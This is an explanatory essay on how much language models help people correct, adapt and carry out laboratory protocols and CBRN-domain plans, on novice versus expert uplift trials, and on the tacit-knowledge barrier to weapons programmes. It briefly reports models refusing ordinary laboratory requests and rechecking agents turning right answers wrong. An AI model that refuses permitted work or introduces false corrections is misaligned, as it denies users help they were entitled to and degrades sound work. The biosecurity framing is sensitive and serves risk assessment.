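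Contradictions are probably easier to repair than omissions because the right value is often still somewhere in the text, whereas a model has to supply a deleted step or number from general knowledge. When a step was missing, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the error as a missing step about 80% of the time but scored only 39 for restoring it. In a trial on 400 of the protocols, LabCompiler's loop of checks and revisions added about 10 points for contradictions and 9 for wrong values, compared with a single attempt, but under 2 for missing steps. The low scores for vague instructions may be a little unfair, because a model that sensibly asked "how much?" would probably not get full marks.

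The students' errors were about as repairable as the planted ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model inside LabCompiler, scored 35.9 on planted errors and 39.5 on real ones when used alone, while LabCompiler scored 46.9 and 45.8. LabCompiler had more trouble classifying the real errors, correctly identifying the type for 54.4% of them compared with 66.9% of the planted ones. Li and colleagues then gave the software a memory of lessons it had drawn from 400 other planted errors with known corrections. This raised its repair score on the students' errors to 55.5 and its accuracy in classifying them to 76.8%, which suggests that planted errors are realistic enough to learn from.

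The students' errors were real, but the experts kept only cases with one clear main defect and a correction they could defend. A beginner's protocol may have several defects, or one that specialists would argue about. Nobody carried out the repaired protocols, so the scores measure agreement with an expert's correction, not success in the lab.

A general coding agent can provide this level of help without specialised software. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged nearly 47 on the planted errors, about the same as LabCompiler without its memory.

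### When the correction is the mistake

A model that changes "leave some lumps" to "beat until smooth" has put an error into a recipe that may have had none. What matters to the baker is the number of errors removed minus the number added. If a recipe has n steps, w of them wrong, and the model repairs each wrong step with probability r and spoils each sound one with probability f, then on average

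net errors removed = w × r − (n − w) × f.

In a hypothetical example, a set of instructions has 20 steps, two of them wrong, and a model fixes 60% of the wrong steps but introduces errors into 5% of the correct ones. On average, it removes 1.2 errors and adds 0.9, a net reduction of 0.3. The new errors cancel most of the benefit because correct steps greatly outnumber wrong ones.

If a single wrong step ruins the batch, the chance that every step is right matters more than the average. The same assumptions give the following chances, with each step treated as independent of the others:

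| Original recipe | Left alone | Model spoils 5% of sound steps | Model spoils 1% of sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong steps | 0% | 14% | 30% |
| No wrong steps | 100% | 36% | 82% |

A model that helps with bad recipes can therefore still do harm when the recipe is good. Bakers can avoid much of this harm by trying the recipe first and asking for repairs only if it fails, at least when a failed batch is a small loss. But if the muffins failed because the baker misread the scale, the model will still be looking for errors in a recipe that has none.

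Hou and colleagues saw a similar pattern on four other benchmarks, which involve DNA sequences and data analysis rather than protocols. They added a second model that interrupted the agent with reminders and requests to recheck its work. The three models they tried as the second model corrected 13, 15 and 16 wrong answers, but made 21, 38 and 40 right answers wrong. On one benchmark, where the agent already got roughly nine in ten answers right, a simple rule that asked for a recheck before submission corrected 2 answers and made 14 right answers wrong. Answers vary a little from run to run, but the losses on that benchmark were too large to be explained by chance. They also fit the arithmetic above, since an agent that is nearly always right has many more right answers to lose by rechecking than wrong ones to fix.

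A novice also doesn't know which changes to accept. A model may advise using 240 ml of milk and beating out the lumps in the same reply, with equally plausible reasons for each. An experienced baker would accept the first change and reject the second. A beginner can ask for a list of every change with its reason, keep the original instructions, and look up the doubtful steps elsewhere, but this takes time and doesn't always show which changes are right. Novices in a laboratory trial did receive wrong advice from models.

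### Writing a plan and improving one

Amazon's July 2026 study is unusual in separately measuring how much a model helps people write a plan from scratch, which Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift, and how much it helps them improve an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift. Revisionist uplift is closer to error correction, although the participants revised their own plans rather than instructions they had found.

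The study had 527 non-experts (the group sizes in its results add up to 531), each working on a planning exercise in the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear domain. Except in the nuclear domain, they had to have passed at least one relevant college course, but they could not have completed a degree in the field. They worked in three groups:

- The crossover group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second.
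- The control-only group planned with a search engine on the first day and did not return.
- The treatment-only group planned with the model from the start.

Gupta and colleagues estimated generative uplift by comparing the treatment-only group's plans with all the first-day plans made without a model. They estimated revisionist uplift by comparing the two versions of each crossover participant's plan. At least two technical and two operational experts scored every plan on measures such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing whether a model had been used.

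Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the same measure improved in both comparisons, and each improvement was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests and worth at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological domain met this standard. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of assisted plans in the biological domain, the lowest share, and 69% in the chemical domain, the highest. Neither of those domains showed material uplift, so good instruction doesn't guarantee a better plan than a search engine would have allowed.

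Requiring both kinds of uplift protects against a fluke in one comparison, but it would also miss a model that was useful only for repairs. The chemical domain came somewhat close to this. Revised plans improved on operational measures but not on technical ones, and the domain did not count as showing material uplift. A developer deciding whether a model should correct people's instructions would want to see the revisionist result separately.

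However, nobody revised a plan on the second day with only a search engine, so the crossover group's improvement combines the model's help with the benefit of another day's work. The comparison probably overstates how much the model helped.

In at least one domain, generative and revisionist uplift were statistically significant in opposite directions, so the model improved plans in one kind of work and made them worse in the other. If revision suffered, false corrections are one possible reason, though revised plans might also have lost useful detail. Because the two effects can differ this much, a test of writing from scratch can't replace a test of revision.

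Before release, Amazon trained the model further and updated its content filters, and no result in the repeated tests exceeded the thresholds. All of these findings come from expert ratings of plans that nobody carried out. The likelihood of success is a forecast, and a wrong step lowers it only if the raters notice the mistake.

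## Fitting instructions to the user, and who gains most

A correct recipe can still be unsuitable for the person using it, as a method for crusty bread is for someone whose only oven is a microwave. The benefit of tailoring instructions depends heavily on who is asking, and trials with novices and with trained scientists have had rather different results.

### How tailoring works

Suppose somebody in a rented flat wants to make pizza for the first time. There are dozens of good recipes online, and they disagree partly because their writers have different ovens. A model that tailors well would handle the request roughly like this:

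1. It establishes what the user knows and has. This user has baked bread twice and owns plain flour, dried yeast, a cast-iron frying pan and an oven that stops at 220 °C.
2. It chooses among published methods. A Neapolitan pizza needs an oven at over 400 °C, which rules it out. A thick pan pizza bakes well at 220 °C in about 20 minutes.
3. It substitutes what is missing. The frying pan replaces the recipe's steel tin, and 7 g of dried yeast replaces 21 g of fresh. Plain flour absorbs less water than the strong flour in the recipe, so the water for 500 g of flour drops from 350 g to about 310 g.
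4. It sets the level of detail. A professional baker would need only the quantities, times and temperatures. This user knows what risen dough looks like, but needs to hear how to check that the underside has browned.
5. It answers follow-up questions. When the dough keeps shrinking back from the edge of the pan, the user asks why, and the model suggests leaving it to rest for ten minutes.

Every fact here is public, including the yeast conversion. But to find the right recipe without help, the user would have to know that the oven's top temperature determines which style of pizza is possible. The choices also affect one another. For instance, a heavy iron pan heats more slowly than a thin tin, so changing the pan may mean changing the baking time.

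The first step is easy to skip, but a model that replies immediately has to guess what the user's kitchen is like. A beginner won't mention the oven's limit unless they know it matters.

Models are quick at the fourth step. According to AISI, they can write a detailed laboratory protocol suited to the reader's knowledge in seconds, while a human expert takes several hours. A user who finds the first version too difficult can ask for another.

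### How well models adapt real protocols

Scientists often adapt published methods. Benchling, which makes software for planning and recording laboratory experiments, turned this work into a test, *BenchBench-Protocol*, in August 2026. Its researchers compared 96 published protocols with versions that scientists had altered for their own experiments, and used each difference to write a question and a marking scheme. A good answer has to deal with the change and its effects on later steps. At least two scientists with doctorates and three or more years of experience reviewed each of the 149 tasks.

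Nine models took the test with internet access. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, GPT-5.6 Sol 47.1%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which came last, 34.1%. Gemini lost some marks because it refused about 7% of the requests, although the requests came from everyday laboratory work.

The models did comparatively well at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion. They did worse when the answer depended on what an expert would consider the most likely explanation or the best approach, which may be why they had trouble with troubleshooting and adaptation. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes answers that sound sensible but overlook how experiments work in practice. Some accepted a measurement without asking about calibration, and others treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't. Singhal is president of Benchling, which offers to help customers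 evaluate and improve AI and so benefits if such gaps seem important. The examples are still believable, because published papers mostly report experiments that worked.

The scores may understate what models can do for a scientist. Benchling chose difficult tasks, and the test allows only one reply, so a model can't ask what equipment the user has. There is no human score for comparison. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models tested, marked all the answers. When Opus 5 re-marked a sample of 20 tasks, it gave every model a higher score and raised its own the most, but it came first under both markers.

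Benchling's researchers also ran every task ten times. Always picking the best of the ten answers would raise Opus 5's score from 59% to 75%. It would raise Kimi K3's from 46% to 63%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which would reach 58%. An experienced scientist could probably get some of that improvement by comparing answers. A beginner who picked one at random would, on average, do no better than with a single reply.

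### What the user brings

A beginner has more to learn from a model than a professional does, and benefits more when the model chooses a method and explains it. But a beginner may not know what to ask, while a trained person asks more precise questions and is more likely to notice a bad answer.

A simple calculation shows how these differences pull in opposite directions. For one step of a task, let q be the chance that the user asks the question that matters, m the chance that the model answers it correctly, and s the chance that the user spots a wrong answer and gets it put right. If the user never asks, the chance of getting the step right is b, the same as without a model. Then

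P(step right) = q × [m + (1 − m) × s] + (1 − q) × b.

Suppose the model is right 70% of the time for both users. The novice has q = 0.4, s = 0.1 and b = 0.1, and the trained user has q = 0.9, s = 0.6 and b = 0.7. All these numbers are invented. The table also shows a task of five such independent steps, which succeeds only if all five are right.

| | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, one step | 10% | 35% |
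| Trained user, one step | 70% | 86% |
| Novice, five steps | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| Trained user, five steps | 17% | 48% |

The novice gains more than the trained user on a single step (25 percentage points versus 16), but the trained user gains more on the whole task (31 points versus about half a point). A test made of separate questions and a trial of a complete project can therefore lead to different conclusions about who gains more, even if both are sound.

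### Results for novices, and how to read an odds ratio

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a virology experiment. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those with only the internet. The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Having 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance of success gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The same odds ratio can describe very different gains:

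| Success without a model | Odds without | Odds multiplied by 4.7 | Success with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.047 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.52 | 34% |
| 50% | 1 | 4.7 | 82% |

AISI gives the odds ratio without the two success rates, so the gain could be anything from a few percentage points to more than thirty.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar odds ratio, 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices' accuracy on biology tasks rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, so they were about three and a half times as likely to answer correctly. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times "more accurate", which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities.

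The study had 57 participants. Ten had no scientific or technical background, and they spent two months on written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long computing task. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. The second score was higher than the 22.2% that experts scored without models, in 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study doesn't show how experts would have done with the same models.

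The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of routine molecular biology, assisted novices scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This result is less convincing because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

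So the novices' answers left out much of the help the models gave. About 83% of novices tried to check the models' output, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. This makes sense when the model is far more reliable on the subject than the person checking it, but deferring would be a bad habit with a model that is often wrong. The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

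Participants may also have misjudged which kind of help mattered. Only 12% rated finding errors as the most useful, far fewer than chose explanations of concepts. Yet when language models classified the written answers, major error corrections appeared 37 percentage points more often in answers from people with model access. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the interval runs from about 6 to 67 points.

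Model access did not help novices on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long design problem in virology. They scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key published paper, and they suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. If they are right, much of the help a model gives novices is in choosing the method, which a librarian could also provide by finding the right paper. But some models also refused to help with this task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

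### Results for trained users

The early trials found no clear gain for anyone. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (January 2024) compared attack plans by 36 people, from novices to experts. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two models, which RAND did not name. Compared with internet-only plans, average scores were slightly higher with one model and slightly lower with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both models were ordinary public versions, which sometimes refused to help.

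OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024). The biologists used a research version that did not refuse. Access to the model improved accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023. Their groups were also small enough that they could have missed a modest benefit.

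Anthropic's 2025 trials were also small. In one, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues write that trials of this kind showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections.

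Later trials recruited biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Graders checked it for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compares the results with those of earlier models:

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical errors |
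|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical errors. The differences between models are less certain, because the groups were small and the biologists with Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, whereas the models that Zhang and colleagues tested often did better alone than with a novice.

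More than a dozen specialists also tried Mythos Preview. Several independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might partly be an illusion, because people have difficulty recognising errors outside their own field.

The Anthropic card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, seems to report the opposite for chemistry, where the model could do more for users with more expertise. The two findings are compatible if general training helps people use the model and gaps in their specialist knowledge leave room for it to help. In that case, trained people working just outside their speciality might gain the most.

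A defensive exercise in the same card fits this idea. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists, and all six pairs used Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, but no pair worked without the model to test this estimate.

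When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The specialists' remaining advantage was in details, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. In a separate test, Anthropic's science fellows found they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions well enough to get useful answers. A generalist with a doctorate is far from a novice, so these exercises can't show that a model replaces scientific training altogether.

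Newer models have not clearly changed these findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry and shared several of its weaknesses.

### What a written plan leaves out

In most of these trials, participants wrote a plan that nobody tried out. They could ask the model to explain or revise something, but they never had a failed result to show it, which would have been the most useful information for fitting the instructions to them.

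Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test the company ran before releasing Beam, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a protocol for a hazardous virology task. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user's 56 points made up about 85% of that group's total.

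Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure uplift directly, but the typical score was zero, so there was little uplift to find on this scale. Yet Beam on its own answered 52% of the text-only questions on the Virology Capabilities Test correctly, compared with 21% for experts. As in the five-step calculation, a model can answer many separate questions well and still leave a novice without a workable plan.

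The company lists troubleshooting, tacit knowledge and laboratory skill among the things the trial didn't capture. Some of these omissions make models look more useful than they are, because a plan with a perfect score may still fail if the person carrying it out lacks laboratory skill. Leaving out troubleshooting probably makes models look less useful than they are.

In the five-step example, suppose both users can tell when a step has failed and can try it up to three times, with the same chance of success each time. The model then raises the novice's chance of finishing from about 0.1% to 20%, and the trained user's from 87% to 99%. The novice now gains more than the trained user, the reverse of the earlier result for the whole task.

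This assumption is optimistic for novices, who often miss their own failures. But it means that a poor score for a written plan doesn't establish how well the same person would do with time, supplies and a model to consult after each failure. Hands-on trials, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, test that more directly.

### Better work without lasting skill

If a model teaches its users, they should need it less over time. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* with staff at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Most participants had no coding experience. Half received access to ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short training session on it. The others received similar training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Everyone had 90 minutes for each of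 two data science tasks, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 couldn't solve them alone.

The analysis covers the 487 people who handed in work. On a scale based on the average performance of BCG's data scientists, consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the others in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. Those who already knew some coding did as well as the data scientists in coding and statistics. Here too, a little training seems to have made the tool more useful.

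Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. That group was worse at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve. The researchers compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes someone stronger only while they wear it.

Three hours of practice is not much, and months of use might well teach people something. BCG and OpenAI staff also took part in the research, although a finding that users learn nothing lasting is not good publicity for either company. If the result holds in other fields, a person who depends on a model for a long project will need to come back at every difficult step, so a refusal late in the project could still matter even if the model answered the earlier questions.

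### Whose gain matters more for risk

People who study biological risk disagree about whether to worry more about novices or experts. The main argument for focusing on novices is their number. If the wish to cause mass harm is equally rare in both groups, nearly everyone who has it will lack the relevant training. A small increase in each novice's chance of success could then add more danger than a large increase for a few specialists.

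In the five-step example without retries, the trained user gains about 57 times as much as the novice, so novices would account for more of the extra successes if more than about 57 of them tried for every trained person who did. With ten steps, the figure is nearly 7,000. The argument from numbers is therefore strongest for short tasks and weakens quickly as steps are added. Retries would strengthen it again if novices recognise their failures.

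One reason to watch experts is that they are likely to benefit from a new model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can discard bad answers. If a developer waits until untrained people succeed in a trial before acting, trained people may have been getting dangerous help for years. Past attacks are another reason to watch experts, since some members of Aum Shinrikyo had advanced scientific training and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States to a government biodefence researcher.

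However, help for experts is hard to distinguish from ordinary usefulness. Anthropic acknowledges that, on a very literal reading of its policy, many models already give expert teams significant help just by making them more productive. A ban on any help to experts would exclude most useful scientific software. Anthropic's policy instead sets one threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make known weapons, and another for giving significant help towards new and more destructive ones, for instance to teams with expert support.

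Expert uplift is also harder to measure. Novices start from roughly the same place, so random assignment produces comparable groups more easily. A biologist three years out of a doctorate and one with a twenty-year career are both experts, but differences between them could hide the model's effect in a small trial. Researchers could instead give each expert two tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order, and compare the two results. The tasks would need to be similarly difficult, and what someone learned from the first could still affect their result on the second.

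The argument about timing seems the stronger one for deciding whom to test first, because a trial with experts can give an earlier warning. But it doesn't show that experts pose most of the danger. That depends on how long the task is and how many people in each group would try it, and trials can't measure how many would try. Tailored help may matter most for people between the two extremes, such as a graduate who has the basic skills but gets stuck on one technique, because they outnumber specialists and can ask better questions than novices. Yet hands-on trials have mostly recruited novices.

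## Know-how that is rarely written down

A beginner with a correct recipe, already adapted to their own kitchen, may still not know when to stop kneading. Cookbooks say to knead until the dough is smooth and elastic, but that means very little to someone who has never felt such dough.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. He began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a friend's face among thousands, for example, but usually can't say how. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* explains that the idea also included the hunches and informed guesses that guide a search before anyone can state them. The idea had a political purpose too. According to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), Polanyi wanted to protect science from government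 planning, and argued that the state could never possess the personal knowledge needed to manage it.

Whether a chatbot can pass on such know-how depends on why nobody has written it down. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, gives Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A model can help a lot when people just haven't put the knowledge into words, but much less when nobody could.

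### A laser that nobody could build from paper

In the classic study, *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed physicists trying to copy a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, and by the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The project wasn't especially demanding, since the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000 and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

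Several of the scientists Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Many visitors still failed at first and had to go back or call again. Four of the twelve main transfers of know-how that Collins traced involved somebody moving to another laboratory for a long stay.

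In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that the wire from a laser's large capacitor to its top electrode had to be short, because a long wire slows a sudden pulse of current too much. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them. Scientists who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. Those working from the diagram naturally put it on the bench, and their laser didn't work.

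Once somebody knows that the length of the wire matters, the instruction takes one sentence. A present-day model could quite possibly supply it, since textbooks explain the effect and the user could send a photograph of the bench. But the successful laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers, and one builder had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. Experts also passed on requirements that turned out not to matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found this impossible, but another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group used aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. A model trained on the equations would probably have recommended using them.

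Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A language model is in a similar position because it has read a great deal but never built anything. One difference is that it may have read accounts by many different builders.

Collins did not conclude that building the laser from papers was impossible. Many early articles served mainly to establish who had been first, and some authors deliberately held details back. Scientists who welcomed visitors might answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing. Collins had also picked a new, experimental field, where unwritten know-how is unusually easy to see. A later article was much more complete, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American laboratory set out to follow it, the staff first telephoned the authors to check the measurements.

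### Unsaid, in the hands, or shared by a group

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, gives two ordinary reasons for this: someone is keeping a secret, or an expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders lacked was knowledge of this kind. A text model can also help most with this kind. It can't supply a well-kept secret, but it can mention what the writer of the recipe took for granted, provided that someone else has mentioned it in a manual, thesis or forum, or that it follows from general principles.

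Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. A written reply can describe what to look for, and can sometimes replace a feeling with a measurement. A baker who can't tell by touch when a loaf is done can check that the middle has reached about 95 °C. Images and video can show things that are hard to describe, such as how far and how fast to stretch the dough, which may be why novices in a laboratory trial valued YouTube so highly. A user can also send a photograph for the model to judge. But the user still has to practise, since even a complete account of the physics of cycling would not teach anyone to balance.

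Collective tacit knowledge depends on the judgement of a group, and Collins sees no foreseeable way to spell it out. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but how much a loaf may vary depends on what the people around the baker accept. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how specialists in gravitational waves decided to ignore a fringe paper, largely because of what they had learned from conversations in closed groups of experts, which language models don't take part in.

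Training data includes written traces of such conversations, in reviews and forum arguments, and SecureBio thinks these helped models on its virology test. A person needs colleagues to learn the rest. How much this matters depends on the goal. Someone who only wants edible bread can ignore what master bakers think of it, but an insider's opinion would be more useful to someone choosing between two contradictory papers.

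The three kinds usually come mixed, as in a story from Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview with a George Mason University researcher who studies weapons programmes. Soviet physicists reported measurements on sapphire crystals so good that Western colleagues suspected the results were made up. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of its scientists showed a British laboratory the technique. The crystal hangs from a greased thread, and the Soviet laboratory had used oil from human skin instead of animal fat. This can be explained in a sentence, but the British group needed about a year of practice to get the same results. Collins (2001) also attributes at least part of the long delay in repeating the measurements to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

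Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also concludes from the story that people persist longer once they have seen that something can be done. A chatbot can tell a user that a result is possible, but after ten failures, that is probably less convincing than having watched somebody do it.

### The case that know-how holds weapons programmes back

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of the bomb and the recollections of its designers. They concluded that if all design work stopped and the last designers had nobody to teach, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. A government that later wanted them would have to reinvent part of what the designers had known.

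Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory, ended up needing several thousand staff, although the project's physicists had expected the design to be easy once they had the nuclear material. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory because its task would be too simple.

Dennis adds that American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 designers at the height of the Cold War. When the United States founded a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers had all the documents from Los Alamos, but their first two tests still failed. They were also deliberately trying unfamiliar designs, so a lack of know-how is only part of the explanation. Dennis concludes, more modestly than MacKenzie and Spinardi,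 that missing know-how makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but is unlikely to stop it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) makes a similar case for biology. It describes written documents as "incomplete reservoirs of knowledge", partly because scientists often modify standard procedures and rarely record the changes (passage reproduced in Eden, Egert and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, 2016).

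Much of the evidence comes from interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. One Soviet institute recruited leading civilian specialists and had instructors from an older facility, but its staff still spent about five years learning the work. American veterans, whose programme had started from nothing, said it had taken them about two decades. Former scientists from both countries first told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that terrorists would find it easy to make biological weapons. They changed their minds when asked to go through the stages, because at each one they remembered something else that a beginner would have to know.

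A story about civilian research, also from Hear This Idea, shows how much some of this knowledge depends on local conditions. A young scientist from Belgium spent a year in a New York laboratory mastering a preparation that ordinary courses teach, but couldn't repeat it back in Belgium, possibly because the water was different. The problem was as much one of troubleshooting as of skill, and a model might have suggested the water as a cause.

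According to a summary by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier, since new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. This argument seems stronger for specialised laboratory software than for chatbots, which people can use in plain language from the first day. But it also applies to chatbots to some extent, because the earlier trials depended heavily on users asking the right questions.

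### Two replies

In October 2026, SecureBio published a reply, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, based on its scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take days to learn and skills that take years. They rank the skills by how long they take to learn, as in this table, which adds equivalents from a bakery.

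| Skill | Time to learn | In a bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | days with supervision, weeks without | shaping a loaf |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | weeks to months | having the oven hot when the dough is ready |
| Recognising common failures | weeks to months | seeing that a loaf needed longer in the oven |
| Adapting a protocol to equipment, scale or conditions | months to years | making a home recipe work for 200 loaves |
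| Diagnosing failures that no documentation covers | years | finding out why the bread fails only on Mondays |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a real barrier, but they don't think the need for the skills at the top should reassure anyone. Training material for those skills is plentiful, a novice can become competent within weeks, and many procedures work despite a fair number of mistakes. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, around 7,500 students take part in the iGEM competition each year, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

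These figures show that ordinary people can learn ordinary laboratory skills, but not that such skills would be enough to cause great harm. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, and most of their disagreement with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is about this premise. The former weapons scientists described full programmes, whose later stages went far beyond basic laboratory work.

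Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, make another argument against the barrier. They argue that people can break down what they call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities, and that a model can give guidance on each in words. Their main historical case is the Norwegian extremist who built and used a large bomb in 2011 with no real scientific training, having learned mostly from material on the internet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their work, notes that his own records describe much more than following instructions, including practical constraints, choices between alternatives and repeated troubleshooting of unexpected problems.

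Brent and McKelvey's example is a man who succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up leave fewer records. Brent and McKelvey consider the chemistry involved more complex than the routine handling of cells and viruses, but complexity isn't the only difficulty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living material is unpredictable and reacts to small differences in handling and surroundings that nobody can fully measure.

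The bomber also had no chatbot. Public text and persistence were enough for him, which partly supports the availability argument. But he spent much of his effort on troubleshooting, which a model might have shortened.

More direct evidence comes from Brent and McKelvey, who held conversations with three models from 2024 about a hazardous biological task and judged the guidance accurate. This shows that the models could put the guidance into words, but not that a novice could act on it, just as an accurate description of kneading doesn't show that the reader can knead. The researchers' definition of tacit knowledge as whatever people can't easily put into words somewhat obscures this gap, because it counts a skill as explicit once someone has described it, even though the reader still has to learn to do it.

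### From armies and classrooms to one person alone

Neither side has much evidence about the person whom both are arguing about, somebody with little training who works without colleagues.

The history of the state programmes may make the task look harder than it would be for such a person. Their goals were usually far larger than a small group's would be, and they had problems unrelated to know-how. Eden and colleagues mention rigid planning, shortages and even faked results in the Soviet programme, which nevertheless produced enormous quantities of material. The American programme was poorly coordinated and given low priority. Later groups also already know that the thing is possible, which the first programmes had to find out.

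Their experience is also old. Dennis describes how a method for copying DNA worked only for the one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands", until manufacturers built the skill into a machine that anyone can buy and learn to use. So the five years that learning took in the 1970s are a poor estimate of how long it would take today.

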